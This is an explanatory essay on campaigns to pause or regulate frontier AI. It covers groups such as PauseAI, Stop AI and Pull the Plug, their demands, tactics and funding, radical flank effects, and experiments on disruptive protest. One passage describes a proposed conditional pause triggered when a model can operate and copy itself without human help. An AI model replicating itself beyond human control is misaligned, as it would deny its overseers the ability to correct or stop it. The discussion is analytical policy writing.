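# How protest and insider advocacy affect campaigns to regulate or pause AI

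## The groups, their tactics and what counts as success

Campaigns to regulate or pause artificial intelligence try to get governments or AI companies to limit the development of the most capable systems. Most of these campaigns stem from fear of superintelligence, which is AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks and that nobody may be able to control. But many protesters care more about jobs, art, data centres or the power of big technology firms. The main targets are the frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

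Campaigners use two broad kinds of tactic. Insider advocacy relies on access to decision-makers, as when a lobbyist briefs a legislator, an expert drafts a clause, or a researcher argues with managers at their own company. Outside pressure comes from beyond the institution making the decision and relies on protest, publicity or mass mobilisation. It ranges from marches and email campaigns to disruptive protest, which is nonviolent but obstructs people or breaks rules, for instance by blocking an office door. Many organisations use both, so the labels describe tactics better than they describe groups.

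Until recently, people worried about AI safety relied almost entirely on insider advocacy, taking jobs at AI companies, in government and at think tanks. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* links this approach to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, Britain's AI Security Institute and parts of the EU's AI Act. Public campaigning began in 2023. That March the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a pause. The letter inspired the name of PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma founded in Utrecht two months later (Goldman, 2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI*). A handful of people came to PauseAI's first protest. Its rally on 21 November 2026 drew about 1,000 (Mills, 2026, *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*).

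### What the campaigns ask for

The mildest common demand is for transparency rules, which let development continue but make companies disclose how they test their models and what dangers they find. The AI Act includes some such rules and also requires red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Licensing goes further by requiring companies to get official permission before they build or release a system. In *The Flood*, Leicht calls current American policy an erratic licensing regime "by executive fiat". Protesters seldom seem to call for licensing. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, which describes a February 2026 march in London, mentions it once, as the suggestion of a musician who wanted to allow only legitimate uses of AI.

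A pause would halt the development of AI systems more capable than today's until stated conditions are met. PauseAI (2024) proposed to stop the training of anything more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, until people know how to build such systems safely and keep them under democratic control. Companies passed that threshold long ago, so the proposal, read literally, would now forbid them to train replacements for products already on sale. PauseAI has since changed its position on whether countries should act alone. The 2024 proposal urged individual countries, above all the United States, to act immediately, and added a global agreement because no country would hold back alone for long. By mid-2026, two PauseAI staff members, da Rui and Fournes, were describing the demand as a binding international treaty and "never a unilateral pause" in *Existential AI safety needs an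 effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*.

Stop AI, a civil resistance group, wants governments to ban smarter-than-human AI permanently. In a poll that the Future of Life Institute published alongside its *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, 64% of Americans backed the position that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. That condition makes the position close to a pause, although the title sounds as absolute as Stop AI's demand.

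So the demands are hard to rank from mild to severe. A pause at the level of GPT-4 would stop a lot of work that Stop AI's permanent ban on superintelligence would allow, but the pause would end once developers met its conditions. Pull the Plug, a British group, is even harder to rank because its demand concerns who decides. Its *About Us* page calls on the UK government to fund citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people hear from experts and then make binding decisions about AI. An assembly might choose a ban, a licensing scheme or no action.

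Groups also ask for different things depending on their allies. The Future of Life Institute, PauseAI and ControlAI, a British nonprofit, all endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), as did American teachers' and actors' unions. Few of the unions' members are likely to have joined to stop superintelligence. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) reported that a nationwide American protest that October called for a freeze on development and also asked Congress to regulate AI.

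### Where the groups stand

The table lists each group's main demand and usual tactics. It includes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California research nonprofit whose president and co-founder together wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

| Group | Main demand or aim | Usual tactics |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Pause by international treaty | Lawful protests, emails to legislators, some briefings |
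| Stop AI | Permanent ban on smarter-than-human AI | Civil disobedience at company offices |
| Stop the AI Race | End to the race between AI companies | Rallies at company offices |
| Pull the Plug | Binding citizens' assemblies | Marches, disruption of industry events |
| ControlAI | Government control of frontier AI | Policy briefings, paid online videos |
| Future of Life Institute | Prohibition on superintelligence | Open letters, polls, grants |
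| MIRI | Treaty banning superintelligence | Policy proposals, a planned march |
| Center for AI Safety | Strategy for managing superintelligence | Papers, a course, expert commentary |

The sharpest split so far has been over lawbreaking. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, who had both been involved in PauseAI, founded Stop AI in 2024. Holly Elmore, the head of PauseAI US, told Goldman that she had thrown them out because they wanted to break the law through civil disobedience. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) likens Stop AI's approach to that of Extinction Rebellion, the British climate group. In a press release for an October 2024 sit-in at OpenAI's gate, Stop AI said that a small group could "very easily" stop the development of human-level AI by repeatedly barricading offices and data centres. In *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024), one of the organisers made a more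 modest claim, that the blockade would trouble the company and draw public attention, but that stopping AI would take many other communities. Stop AI removed both founders in 2025, and five co-leaders now run it.

PauseAI US is separate from the global PauseAI federation, and relations between them are poor. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*, which takes the federation's side, describes a recent, bitter split. Stop the AI Race is smaller than either group. Elmore spoke at its San Francisco protest in March 2026. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* put the crowd at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people.

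The groups with the most far-reaching demands do not always use the most disruptive tactics. Stop AI combines the two, but the Future of Life Institute and MIRI do not. The Future of Life Institute pursues a prohibition on superintelligence with signatures and opinion polls. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *March to Stop Superintelligence* announces a march in Washington for a treaty banning the technology worldwide, and the organisers will hold the march only if 100,000 people sign up beforehand.

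Pull the Plug, by contrast, combines a moderate demand, a citizens' assembly, with disruptive tactics. It says it is neither against technology nor anti-AI, but its members set out to disrupt technology events. A Guardian report, preserved in Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*, follows four of them into a London hotel, where they unfurled a banner at an industry dinner at which an executive of the chip maker Nvidia was due to speak. Frieda Lurken, who co-founded Pull the Plug, had earlier co-founded Extinction Rebellion, and some of the group's roughly 300 members came from climate groups that block roads. Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, told the Guardian that such direct action is "extremely counterproductive". PauseAI had nonetheless run the February march in London jointly with Pull the Plug.

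"Radical" can describe a large demand or a disruptive tactic. Either could produce the radical flank effect, in which a movement's radical part affects the success of its moderate part. Evidence about people who block roads may not apply to people who call for a worldwide ban without disruptive tactics.

da Rui and Fournes offer a different sorting, by role. They class ControlAI and MIRI as reformers who work inside institutions, and cast PauseAI as the organiser of a public that politicians can see and count. On their account PauseAI marches in order to show how many people care, with no wish to defy anyone. This is a self-description from a fundraising appeal, but the group's conduct mostly bears it out. It held a conference at the European Parliament that eight members attended, and its German chapter has briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag.

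### Money

PauseAI's leaders say they have run the whole federation, in more than 15 countries, on less than $600,000 since 2023. Its largest funder is the Future of Life Institute. By comparison, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that wealthy technology donors put "hundreds of millions of dollars" over a decade into nonprofits and grants to persuade elite institutions to treat human extinction from AI as a serious risk. Even $200 million would be more than 300 times the PauseAI figure.

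The two figures are not directly comparable. The larger one covers a longer period, and the money helped supply staff to AI companies, universities and think tanks, much of whose work had nothing to do with passing a law. The smaller one excludes PauseAI US and the value of volunteers' time. But PauseAI's funding also looks small in narrower comparisons. The Future of Life Institute's programme for online videos and other media plans to spend $100,000 a month, which would match PauseAI's three-year total in six months. Coefficient Giving, one of the largest funders in the field, now offers up to $20 million in seed funding to a single new organisation working on technical AI safety and the infrastructure around it. PauseAI said it needed $300,000 a year to survive and about $1 million to grow as planned.

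Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, calls grassroots groups "very underfunded" compared with the rest of AI safety. Gates founded such a group and is not neutral, but the numbers above make the claim hard to dispute. They don't show whether the money would do more good there. Leicht's essay counts only a handful of AI safety advocacy organisations in Washington. Donors paid for a great deal of research and less lobbying, so the gap between protest and lobbying itself is probably much narrower than 300 to one.

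The distinction between insider groups and public campaigning has also become less clear. ControlAI, which briefs politicians, also pays established creators to make videos about the danger from AI. One of these videos reached 1.6 million views, and a ControlAI-sponsored episode of the science programme SciShow reached 1.8 million. The videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026.

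Much of the money on both sides comes from the industry that the campaigns want to restrain. Pull the Plug's organisers say their backer is an anonymous person who works in AI. Leicht expects a surge in political donations from AI company employees as their firms go public. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects the field's main individual donors also hold much of their wealth in AI. If so, a crash in AI valuations would reduce funding for research institutes and protest groups at the same time.

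### Four outcomes

People who argue about whether protest "works" often have different results in mind. Four are worth keeping apart:

- Attention, or salience, is how much notice people take of an issue, whichever side they are on. News coverage and internet searches are rough measures of it, and so is the rank that people give the issue among their concerns.
- Support for the cause is agreement with what campaigners want, such as a pause or stricter rules. Opinion polls measure it directly.
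- Support for a particular group is how far people like it, trust it, feel that they have something in common with it, or would join or fund it.
- Decisions are what governments and companies actually do: a law, a treaty, a cancelled training run.

Public support for regulating AI is high, but attention to extinction, the danger that most concerns campaigners, is low. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, only 5% of Americans backed the status quo of unregulated development. The institute is an advocacy group, but 80,000 Hours' *Feel powerless about AI risk?* likewise reports that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia think AI is advancing dangerously fast, though it adds that the issue is not yet extremely important to them. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranks extinction lowest among its worries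 about AI, below job losses and damage to human relationships.

A legislator's agreement does not always lead to a decision either. Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, told PauseAI that she agreed with its position but asked for more public support. PauseAI uses this story to raise money, and one politician is weak evidence, but it explains why an organisation might focus on voters when a legislator is already persuaded.

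Support for a group can also change for reasons unrelated to its tactics. In one week of autumn 2026, 681 people signed up to volunteer for PauseAI, up from about 100 a week shortly before. The trigger was the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, who warned that superintelligence could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

A single tactic can advance one of these outcomes while setting back another. In 2021, Insulate Britain blocked major roads to demand that the government insulate the country's homes. Blocking a motorway makes the news because it delays thousands of drivers, but the delay also makes people dislike the protesters. The protests were unpopular, yet Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest, credits them with greatly raising the profile of home insulation. Insulate Britain itself said that its direct action had not achieved its goals. More moderate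 groups then made progress on the issue, and Transformer reports that real policy changes followed. It is uncertain how much of this the roadblocks caused, because British gas prices were rising steeply in the same months and would have drawn attention to insulation anyway.

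## Why radical and moderate tactics might help or harm each other

Insulate Britain produced a positive radical flank effect if its roadblocks helped quieter groups make progress on home insulation. The sociologist Herbert Haines was the first to study such effects systematically, in work on the American civil rights and Black Power movements. In *Radical Flank Effects*, Haines describes them as interactions between radicals, moderates and third parties outside the movement that can raise or lower the moderates' reputation and effectiveness. The third parties might be voters, donors, officials or a target company. Haines classes a group as radical or moderate by how legitimate its goals, rhetoric and tactics seem to the relevant outside audience, so a group can go from radical to moderate without changing its behavior.

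*Harnessing Purity and Pragmatism* (Conner and Epstein, 2007) reports the sociologist Doug McAdam's account of how radicals helped moderates in the US civil rights movement. Martin Luther King began as the radical newcomer, and the rise of his organisation brought mainstream support to the older National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP). Once the Black Power movement emerged, white leaders became much more willing to meet King. Radicals may get little thanks for this help. According to McAdam, the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee knew it deserved more credit for King's success than it was getting, and accepted that for the sake of the movement.

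Haines's best-known evidence concerns donations to civil rights organisations. A reviewer in Southern Changes, a magazine about the American South, could not tell from his book how Haines chose the organisations for his scale from moderate to radical. This is a serious worry for any historical study of this kind, because a researcher who already knows which groups won concessions may be inclined to class the winners as moderates.

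### How radicals could help moderates

The simplest mechanism is contrast, in which, according to Grandy and Hiatt, radical tactics make other groups look more reasonable to the people the movement wants to influence. A moderate proposal looks burdensome to a company that compares it with doing nothing, but attractive next to what the radicals want, so the company may agree to a meeting it would once have refused. Ingrid Newkirk, who founded the animal rights group PETA, told Conner and Epstein that the Animal Liberation Front's raids on fur farms made PETA seem less threatening. PETA activists were themselves throwing red paint on fashion-show runways at the time.

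A large demand may make other groups seem moderate by contrast, even without any disruption. In the late 1990s the Sierra Club, an American conservation group, came out against all logging on federal land. Hoffman (2009), in *Shades of Green*, writes that this shut the club out of negotiations with the government but gave other environmental groups more bargaining power. Hoffman does not measure that power. Still, the club's demand is a closer parallel to a call for a worldwide ban on superintelligence than road blockades are.

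Besides making moderate proposals look more reasonable by contrast, radicals can help moderates by creating a crisis that makes those proposals harder to refuse. They cause disruption, such as lost sales or public disorder, that will continue until the target gives way. The target would rather settle with a group that seems likely to keep an agreement, and moderates often have a proposal ready. Chenoweth and Schock (2015), who studied armed groups operating alongside nonviolent campaigns, list a crisis resolved in the moderates' favour among the positive effects that scholars have proposed. Haines interpreted the civil rights laws of the 1960s this way. The laws met old demands of the NAACP and the National Urban League, such as integrated schools and protected voting rights, while more radical demands were also being made.

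A popular example from business is the American office-supply chain Staples. In the simplified version of the story, Rainforest Action Network protested against Staples while the business-friendly Environmental Defense Fund negotiated a deal with it. Hoffman gives a hypothetical case with the same structure, in which Friends of the Earth threatens to protest at an office-supply company and the World Resources Institute helps the company develop recycled products.

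Protest and negotiation were harder to separate at Staples, where the leading protesters were also negotiators. Grist, an environmental news site, listed Rainforest Action Network among the groups picketing the stores over paper made from old-growth trees. But ForestEthics and the Dogwood Alliance led the campaign, which lasted two years and involved 600 protests, according to INDY Week, a North Carolina newspaper. Volunteers also wrote to shareholders and telephoned executives. In November 2002 the company promised to phase out products from endangered forests and to sell more recycled paper. Staples (2002) said it had worked on the policy with environmental groups, including ForestEthics and the Dogwood Alliance.

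The Staples case is therefore decent evidence that sustained pressure can get a company to negotiate. It doesn't provide good evidence for a radical flank effect, which requires a group other than the one applying the pressure to benefit. The settlement also fell short of the campaigners' original demand for 50% recycled content across all paper products within two years. Trillium's *Nailing Down Staples' Forest Commitments*, a follow-up by an investment firm, put the average at 30% and quoted campaigners who were still waiting for progress on endangered forests. One organiser had hoped that rival chains would quickly follow Staples, but OfficeMax still had no comparable policy.

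Radicals can also help by drawing attention. When a blockade gets an issue into the news, reporters and legislators look for someone who can explain it and suggest a workable response. This can happen even if nobody thinks better of the moderates or compares them with the radicals. But the moderates have to be ready to respond, and the coverage has to be about the issue. If a blockade over home insulation led to a week of stories about delayed ambulances, it would do little for the insulation campaign.

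### How radicals could harm moderates

Most people do not follow a movement's internal politics, and may blame the whole movement for what one group does. Grandy and Hiatt call this a comparison effect, in which radical tactics make moderates seem similar to the radicals. In a 2023 online discussion of AI advocacy, a campaigner for a ban on fur farming said that people who were neutral or even sympathetic often objected to the campaign's tactics, meaning spilling paint on coats and letting animals out of cages, though the campaigner's organisation had never done either.

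Radical tactics can also make people identify less with a movement, even when they know that its radical and moderate groups are separate. Someone who watches one group block an ambulance may conclude that people who care about the issue are not like them, and then drift away from the cause or at least stop wanting to be seen with it. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports experiments in which identification with the activists drove the effects on public support.

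A radical act can also give opponents a pretext for repression. Officials who already want to restrict a movement can present its most extreme members as typical, then use the resulting alarm to justify heavier policing, investigations or an end to meetings. These measures also harm moderates who had no part in the act. This could happen even if public opinion barely moved, because officials only need an excuse their own supporters will accept.

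The same radical action can make moderates look reasonable by contrast or get them blamed for it. Which happens probably depends on whether the audience can tell the groups apart, so an open quarrel between them may help the moderates. McCammon, Bergner and Arch studied the campaign for an Equal Legal Rights Amendment in Texas from the late 1950s to the early 1970s. In *Are You One of Those Women?* (2015), they concluded that conflict inside the women's movement could benefit activists by fuelling a radical flank effect. If the same is true of AI campaigns, PauseAI's public rejection of lawbreaking may protect it more than staying silent about Stop AI would.

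### What insiders gain and give up

Insider advocacy gives a group more influence over a company, but it also makes the group easier for the company to influence. A group that works with a company learns which changes are feasible and who can approve them. Once managers learn that the group can keep a confidence, they may discuss problems they would not admit to outsiders. But Hoffman points out that money, access and ideas also flow from the company to the group.

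Insider advocates can be captured without being bribed, because those who depend on access have a reason to avoid requests that might end it. Friendship adds to this reluctance, since it is hard to believe that people one likes and respects are doing something terrible. Over time, advocates may drop awkward demands before anyone objects. This self-censorship is difficult to detect from outside because an insider who has given up behaves much like one who is being patient.

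Hoffman mapped the corporate ties of 69 American environmental groups with large budgets. The 44 groups with such ties had average budgets of $24.3 million, against $7.6 million for the 25 without. Big groups may simply attract more partners, and the difference does not show that the money captured anyone or that working with business is safer for an organisation. Conner and Epstein describe research by Nicholas Switanek, then a doctoral student at Stanford, who sorted more than 12,000 environmental nonprofits by whether they worked with companies. Those that worked with companies folded at a higher rate between 1999 and 2006. The two findings are compatible, since Hoffman looked only at the largest organisations, which had survived.

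Switanek's explanation was that many supporters join a group partly to express opposition to the mainstream, and lose interest when it starts to resemble a business. For example, Greenpeace's members and employees were unhappy when it began to work with companies in a less confrontational style in the mid-1990s. According to Hoffman, the group repaired its image in 1995 with a commando-style action against the Brent Spar, an oil installation, and made sure the media were there.

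Some organisations manage to use both radical and moderate tactics. The Environmental Defense Fund protested and sued in 2007 to stop the energy company TXU from building coal-fired power plants in Texas. When negotiators working on a buyout of TXU invited the group to join the talks, it hired an investment bank as an adviser.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Attention and support can move in opposite directions. A rough way to combine them is to estimate the votes at stake on an issue by multiplying its salience (the share of voters who would decide their vote on that issue) by the gap between support and opposition. All the numbers below are invented.

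If 5% of voters choose a candidate based on AI regulation, and they favor it 60–40, then 3% of the electorate would vote for a candidate because of a pro-regulation stance and 2% would vote against, a net gain of 1 percentage point. A disruptive protest could double the share of voters who decide on this issue while reducing support for regulation.

| Invented case | Salience | Support–opposition | Votes at stake |
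|---|---|---|---|
| Before the protest | 5% | 60–40 | 1 point |
| Larger loss of support | 10% | 55–45 | 1 point |
| Smaller loss of support | 10% | 58–42 | 1.6 points |
| Unpopular cause, no protest | 5% | 45–55 | −0.5 points |
| Unpopular cause, after protest | 10% | 45–55 | −1 point |

When salience doubles, the campaign benefits as long as it keeps more than half of its original lead. A campaign that starts with a 60–40 split can lose almost five points of support and still benefit, but one that starts at 52–48 must lose less than one. If most people oppose a cause, more attention hurts it even if the protest changes nobody's mind. By this arithmetic, high support for regulating AI and low attention to extinction are a fairly good starting position for protest, but publicising a demand with a thin majority is much riskier.

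The model leaves out a great deal, and the most important omission may be time. If attention falls back to 5% after a month while the split stays at 55–45, the candidate's gain drops to half a point, half of what it was before the protest. The model also leaves out the possibility that the people who care most about an issue divide differently from everyone else. If the protest mainly motivated opponents, so that the new 5% split 40–60, the new 5% would exactly cancel out the original 5%.

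The formula also treats support as a single thing, although a voter may want AI regulation but reject a pause. Votes are only one source of pressure, and the formula leaves out donors, legislators who stop returning a lobbyist's calls, and what companies do when no election is near.

### Public pressure and how companies respond

People who worry about AI have argued over these mechanisms since public campaigning began, mostly by analogy. Holly Elmore made the case for public advocacy in a 2023 debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where people in AI safety often discuss strategy. She thought the field was using only insider tactics, which were half of those available, and that public pressure would directly help the insiders. For example, the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that tested models for dangerous abilities, had to worry about companies denying it access. If the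 public were alarmed enough, Elmore argued, companies might beg for such tests to relieve pressure from the public and the government. She also expected a call for a pause to make smaller measures look moderate and to shift the burden of proof onto companies, which would have to show that their products were safe.

Elmore's main analogy was the animal movement. The Good Food Institute celebrated an investment by the meat company Tyson Foods in a start-up developing alternatives to slaughtered meat, while the Humane League ran social media campaigns against Tyson. The example shows that friendly and hostile groups can deal with the same company at the same time, but Elmore gave no evidence on whether the campaigns made the investment more likely.

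One commenter feared that protest would politicise the issue, and wondered whether Microsoft executives would have signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk if protests had begun six months earlier. Another accepted much of Elmore's case but distinguished outside pressure from hostility, with King's most famous speech as an example of outside pressure that was conciliatory. Elmore agreed that friendly tactics should come first, and said that even bland advocacy would be new in a field that had done so little of it. She would not permanently rule out nonviolent hostility, because she thinks it sometimes works where nothing else does.

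Another participant in the debate, who thought that the best work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) happens inside AI companies, opposed any public pressure for a pause. This participant argued that a company can put only limited effort into safety, and that the public rewards safety work it can see and understand, while the most valuable research is technical and hard to explain. A company under public pressure would therefore move its effort towards whatever looks good, and in the extreme case would replace its safety researchers with compliance and public relations staff.

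Governments could make the same mistake if the public turned against one training method, because legislators might restrict it so heavily that companies adopted a more dangerous one. This participant wanted a conditional pause, which would begin only when a model failed a safety threshold, such as by completing most of the tests in a set that measures whether it can operate and copy itself without human help. The public would probably not ask for a conditional pause, because a mass campaign has "about five words" to state its demand.

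This is a good argument against some kinds of pressure, but it assumes companies will choose well when the public leaves them alone. Companies already answer to investors and customers, few of whom can judge alignment research either. Elmore's answer was that campaigners supply the spirit of a law and specialists write the letter. That works if specialists are still involved when the drafting starts and if politicians care about the difference.

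The same critic questioned the animal analogy because The Humane League is independent of the meat companies it negotiates with, whereas many of the people best placed to be the friendly negotiator in AI work for the companies under pressure. A radical flank might give these employees more influence with management, but it might equally lead management to treat them as part of the problem. The critic viewed the campaigners more favourably when they protested against Meta, because earlier protests had targeted the companies that took safety most seriously and so risked putting those companies at a disadvantage.

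### Whether to build a movement

The most detailed case against a popular campaign came two years later, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* by the policy writer Anton Leicht. He accepts that vocal activists can help moderates if the public sees the two as clearly distinct. He thinks this is very unlikely in AI safety, where protest groups and policy organisations often share funders and few outsiders know the field well enough to tell them apart. He cites as a precedent the damage that AI safety suffered from the downfall of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried. That precedent supports his claim that blame spreads easily, but it also shows that a field can suffer guilt by association through a wealthy backer, even without protesters.

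Leicht's second worry is that organised support looks fake. He thinks politicians care less about a few thousand activists than about the wider public mood the activists seem to reflect. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws. Leicht believes they did so because they thought the opposition was genuine, and that the moratorium's supporters could have discredited that opposition if AI safety donors had visibly built a movement beforehand. PauseAI campaigned against the moratorium, but Leicht considers its contribution too small to have made the opposition look fake.

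He also expects a movement to drift from its original goal. Useful AI policy changes as the technology does, and popular movements find it hard to change their demands without infighting. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design because everyone could count the deaths. No one can observe a fall in the risk of extinction, so activists have no agreed way to tell whether new demands are working. Other causes with more popular appeal, such as hostility to big technology firms, could then take over the movement.

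PauseAI's record so far supports parts of Leicht's argument. Its GPT-4 threshold became outdated, as Leicht would predict, and the Future of Life Institute funds PauseAI while also campaigning under its own name. But PauseAI was able to drop its call for countries to act alone. Changing position is probably easier for a small organisation with committed members than for the mass movement Leicht has in mind.

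Leicht's critics mostly reply that staying out is no longer possible. Alex McCoy, who works on left-wing coalitions at the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that Congress will deal with AI regardless, and that whichever constituencies organise will shape the result. Transformer's article adds that the field's habit of working in private left a gap that industry lobbyists and populist politicians have filled. Extinction already ranks last among the public's worries about AI, so other causes could do little to push it further aside.

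This reply seems strong against a policy of silence but weaker against what Leicht recommends. He favours groups that speak for a particular constituency, such as artists worried about copyright or young people. Encode, which speaks for young people, has worked on legislation against child sexual abuse material. Such groups are harder to capture and less likely to embarrass safety organisations. But they are also less likely to ask for a pause, and an opponent who traces their funding could call them fake too.

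### Judgement and honesty

The remaining arguments are about how each role affects the people in it. *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate* (Shlegeris, 2025) argues that moderates have an easier time thinking clearly. Buck Shlegeris works at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that develops relatively cheap safety measures and tries to persuade AI companies to adopt them. A "moderate" here is someone who does that kind of work, and a "radical" is someone who campaigns for costly restrictions, as PauseAI and MIRI do.

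Moderates talk mainly to AI company staff who know a lot about AI. These staff object immediately to bad arguments, and a good conversation with them may change the moderate's mind. Radicals address politicians and the public, who know less and whose attention they must first win, so radicals feel less pressure to get details right and more pressure to sound confident. Shlegeris thinks this difference in audience has a large effect, but adds that it does not make the moderates' strategy correct, and that working inside an AI company poses substantial risks to a person's judgement.

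Eliezer Yudkowsky, the co-founder of MIRI, answered that moderates are people selected for believing things that sound moderate. His main example was a 2020 report, influential among moderates, whose median forecast for human-level AI was around 2050, which now looks late. Other commenters pointed out that the report gave a wide range of dates, and that a couple of bad forecasts are not enough to show which group reasons better. People can also use moderate methods without holding moderate beliefs. Someone who expects disaster may still decide that improving a company's testing is the most useful thing to do.

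A less heated objection was that the argument resembled looking for lost keys under a streetlight. It is easier to think clearly about which cheap precautions a company might accept than about how to transform the governance of AI, but the harder question may be the one that matters. The objection limits what follows from Shlegeris's argument but does not refute it. Campaigners still have to judge how fast AI is advancing and how dangerous it is, and informed critics would help them do so. A PauseAI volunteer with a background in machine learning rejected the suggestion that radicals ignore the details of company politics, and cited a campaign over Google DeepMind's testing commitments that had considered how the company's staff would feel. But the volunteer admitted to struggling to have real two-way conversations with people at the leading companies.

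Moderates are tempted to say less than they believe. In 2023, Connor Leahy, who then ran the AI start-up Conjecture, and Gabe accused people in AI safety of publicly backing weaker measures because those seemed feasible, while privately thinking that all progress towards human-level AI should stop. They argued that hiding a belief in a way that predictably misleads people is lying. They also thought it was bad strategy, because politicians and others had repeatedly told them that most of the field disagreed with them, which they blamed on colleagues who kept quiet. Their main example was responsible scaling policies, in which companies promise extra safeguards as their models become more capable. Supporters described these policies as a pragmatic middle ground, which made a halt look extreme.

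Haines asked how contrast with radicals affects the standing of moderates. Leahy and Gabe's complaint describes the same mechanism in the other direction, with moderates hurting the standing of radicals. Their strategic point holds whether or not anyone lied.

The charge of lying is harder to support. One commenter pointed out that a person who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15, as long as they don't deny wanting $20. Another suspected that many of the people accused of lying simply disagreed, and feared that the accusation would make every real disagreement look like a cover-up. As evidence, Leahy and Gabe cited private conversations that readers could not check.

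Some public conduct fits the charge better. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as having written that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and then asked about jobs. Altman answered about jobs, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who was also testifying, told the senators that jobs were not Altman's worst fear. Pressed again, Altman said that he feared causing "significant harm to the world", but did not mention extinction. A lobbyist who backs a transparency bill can avoid this problem by saying once, in public, that they would prefer a pause, though they may lose some of the access that Leicht wants to protect.

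## Experiments on how radical groups affect support for moderate ones

Historical cases are weak evidence of whether radicals help or harm moderates, because the radicals may be reacting to how well the moderates are doing. If a group starts blocking roads because a quieter rival is getting all the attention, the roadblocks can look like the cause of the rival's success. In experiments, researchers avoid this problem by writing several accounts of a protest, randomly assigning people to read one, and comparing their answers. Most of these experiments concern climate change, and the rest cover causes such as animal rights and abortion.

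### Support for the protesters and their cause

In the best-known experiments, participants read about only one protest group. *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six of these, three of them preregistered, meaning the researchers recorded their plans before collecting data. The researchers counted a protest as extreme if people saw it as harmful to others, highly disruptive or both, so a peaceful road blockade could qualify. According to Stanford Social Innovation Review, they recruited their American participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. *New psychology research finds extreme protest actions reduce popular support* (Dolan, 2020) gives the total number of participants as 3,399.

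The Washington Examiner's *The Activist's Dilemma* describes some of the stories that participants read. In one, animal rights activists either marched outside a testing laboratory or broke in and released the animals. Another was a news article about a Black Lives Matter march, and only some participants' version included a violent chant about the police. Other participants read about activists who blocked the entrance to an abortion clinic, or who stopped carloads of Trump supporters from reaching a rally.

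In all six experiments, the extreme version of the protest reduced support for the movement, and in five it also reduced support for the movement's central cause. People's earlier views made little difference. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that conservatives became less supportive of the anti-abortion activists who blocked the clinic, and liberals became less supportive of the anti-Trump protesters who blocked the road. Feinberg told Dolan that extreme anti-Trump protests made people more willing to support Trump.

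Activists do not seem to expect this. In a pilot study, the same researchers surveyed 121 activists, and all but seven were at least somewhat willing to take extreme action. These activists thought such action would increase popular support for their causes.

Later studies have repeatedly found that disruption reduces support for the protesters themselves, but whether it also damages their cause is much less settled. Jarren Nylund of the University of Queensland and colleagues tested the two effects separately, in experiments described in Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025). They had 178 Australian psychology students and a politically representative sample of 511 British adults read about climate activists who either held a peaceful rally with placards or blockaded a building and defaced it with spray paint.

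Both samples judged the disruptive activists more immoral, identified with them less and supported them less. The British participants also answered more detailed questions about climate change, and those who had read about the blockade were more concerned about climate change and more inclined to act than those who had read about the rally. Nylund found no fall in support for the wider climate movement. The rise in concern is encouraging for protesters, but it comes from one sample in which only about 255 people read about each tactic.

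Nylund's team also varied the target, which was either a fossil fuel company's headquarters or a place where ordinary people shop. To their surprise, this made no difference. The target did matter in *The Target of a Protest*, an experiment in which 367 people in Britain read a mock BBC article. Participants thought worse of extreme protest than of moderate protest, and the gap was larger when protesters targeted the general public at a shopping centre. If that result is right, Stop AI's sit-ins at OpenAI's gate should alienate fewer people than a road blockade would.

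The stories in these experiments often differ in several ways at once. A blockade with spray paint, for example, differs from a rally in its legality, the damage it does and whom it obstructs. In *Worth the Risk?*, Joly, Wagner and Carstens (2025) tried to isolate the effect of obstruction. In June 2023 they gave 1,698 German residents an invented news report of an unannounced climate protest beside the transport ministry in Berlin. In one version the activists stood in a park next to the building, and in another they blocked the adjacent street. In a third, they blocked the street and a driver used force against them. The researchers included this version because violence against peaceful protesters had won sympathy for the American civil rights movement.

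On a scale from 1 to 11, average support for the activists' actions was 8.0 for the protest in the park, 5.9 for the blockade and 5.6 for the blockade in which a driver attacked the protesters. The last two figures are too close to distinguish, so the attack did not measurably increase support. Green voters, the activists' natural allies, rated the blockade lower when it included the attack. Support for the activists' demands was about the same in all three versions.

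This sample came from social media and a mailing list, and was 67% male and more left-wing than Germany as a whole. The researchers kept the violence mild for ethical reasons. More revealingly, 23% of those who read about the protest in the park later said the activists had blocked the street. The group Last Generation had been gluing its members to German roads for months, and one short article may have done little to change people's existing impressions.

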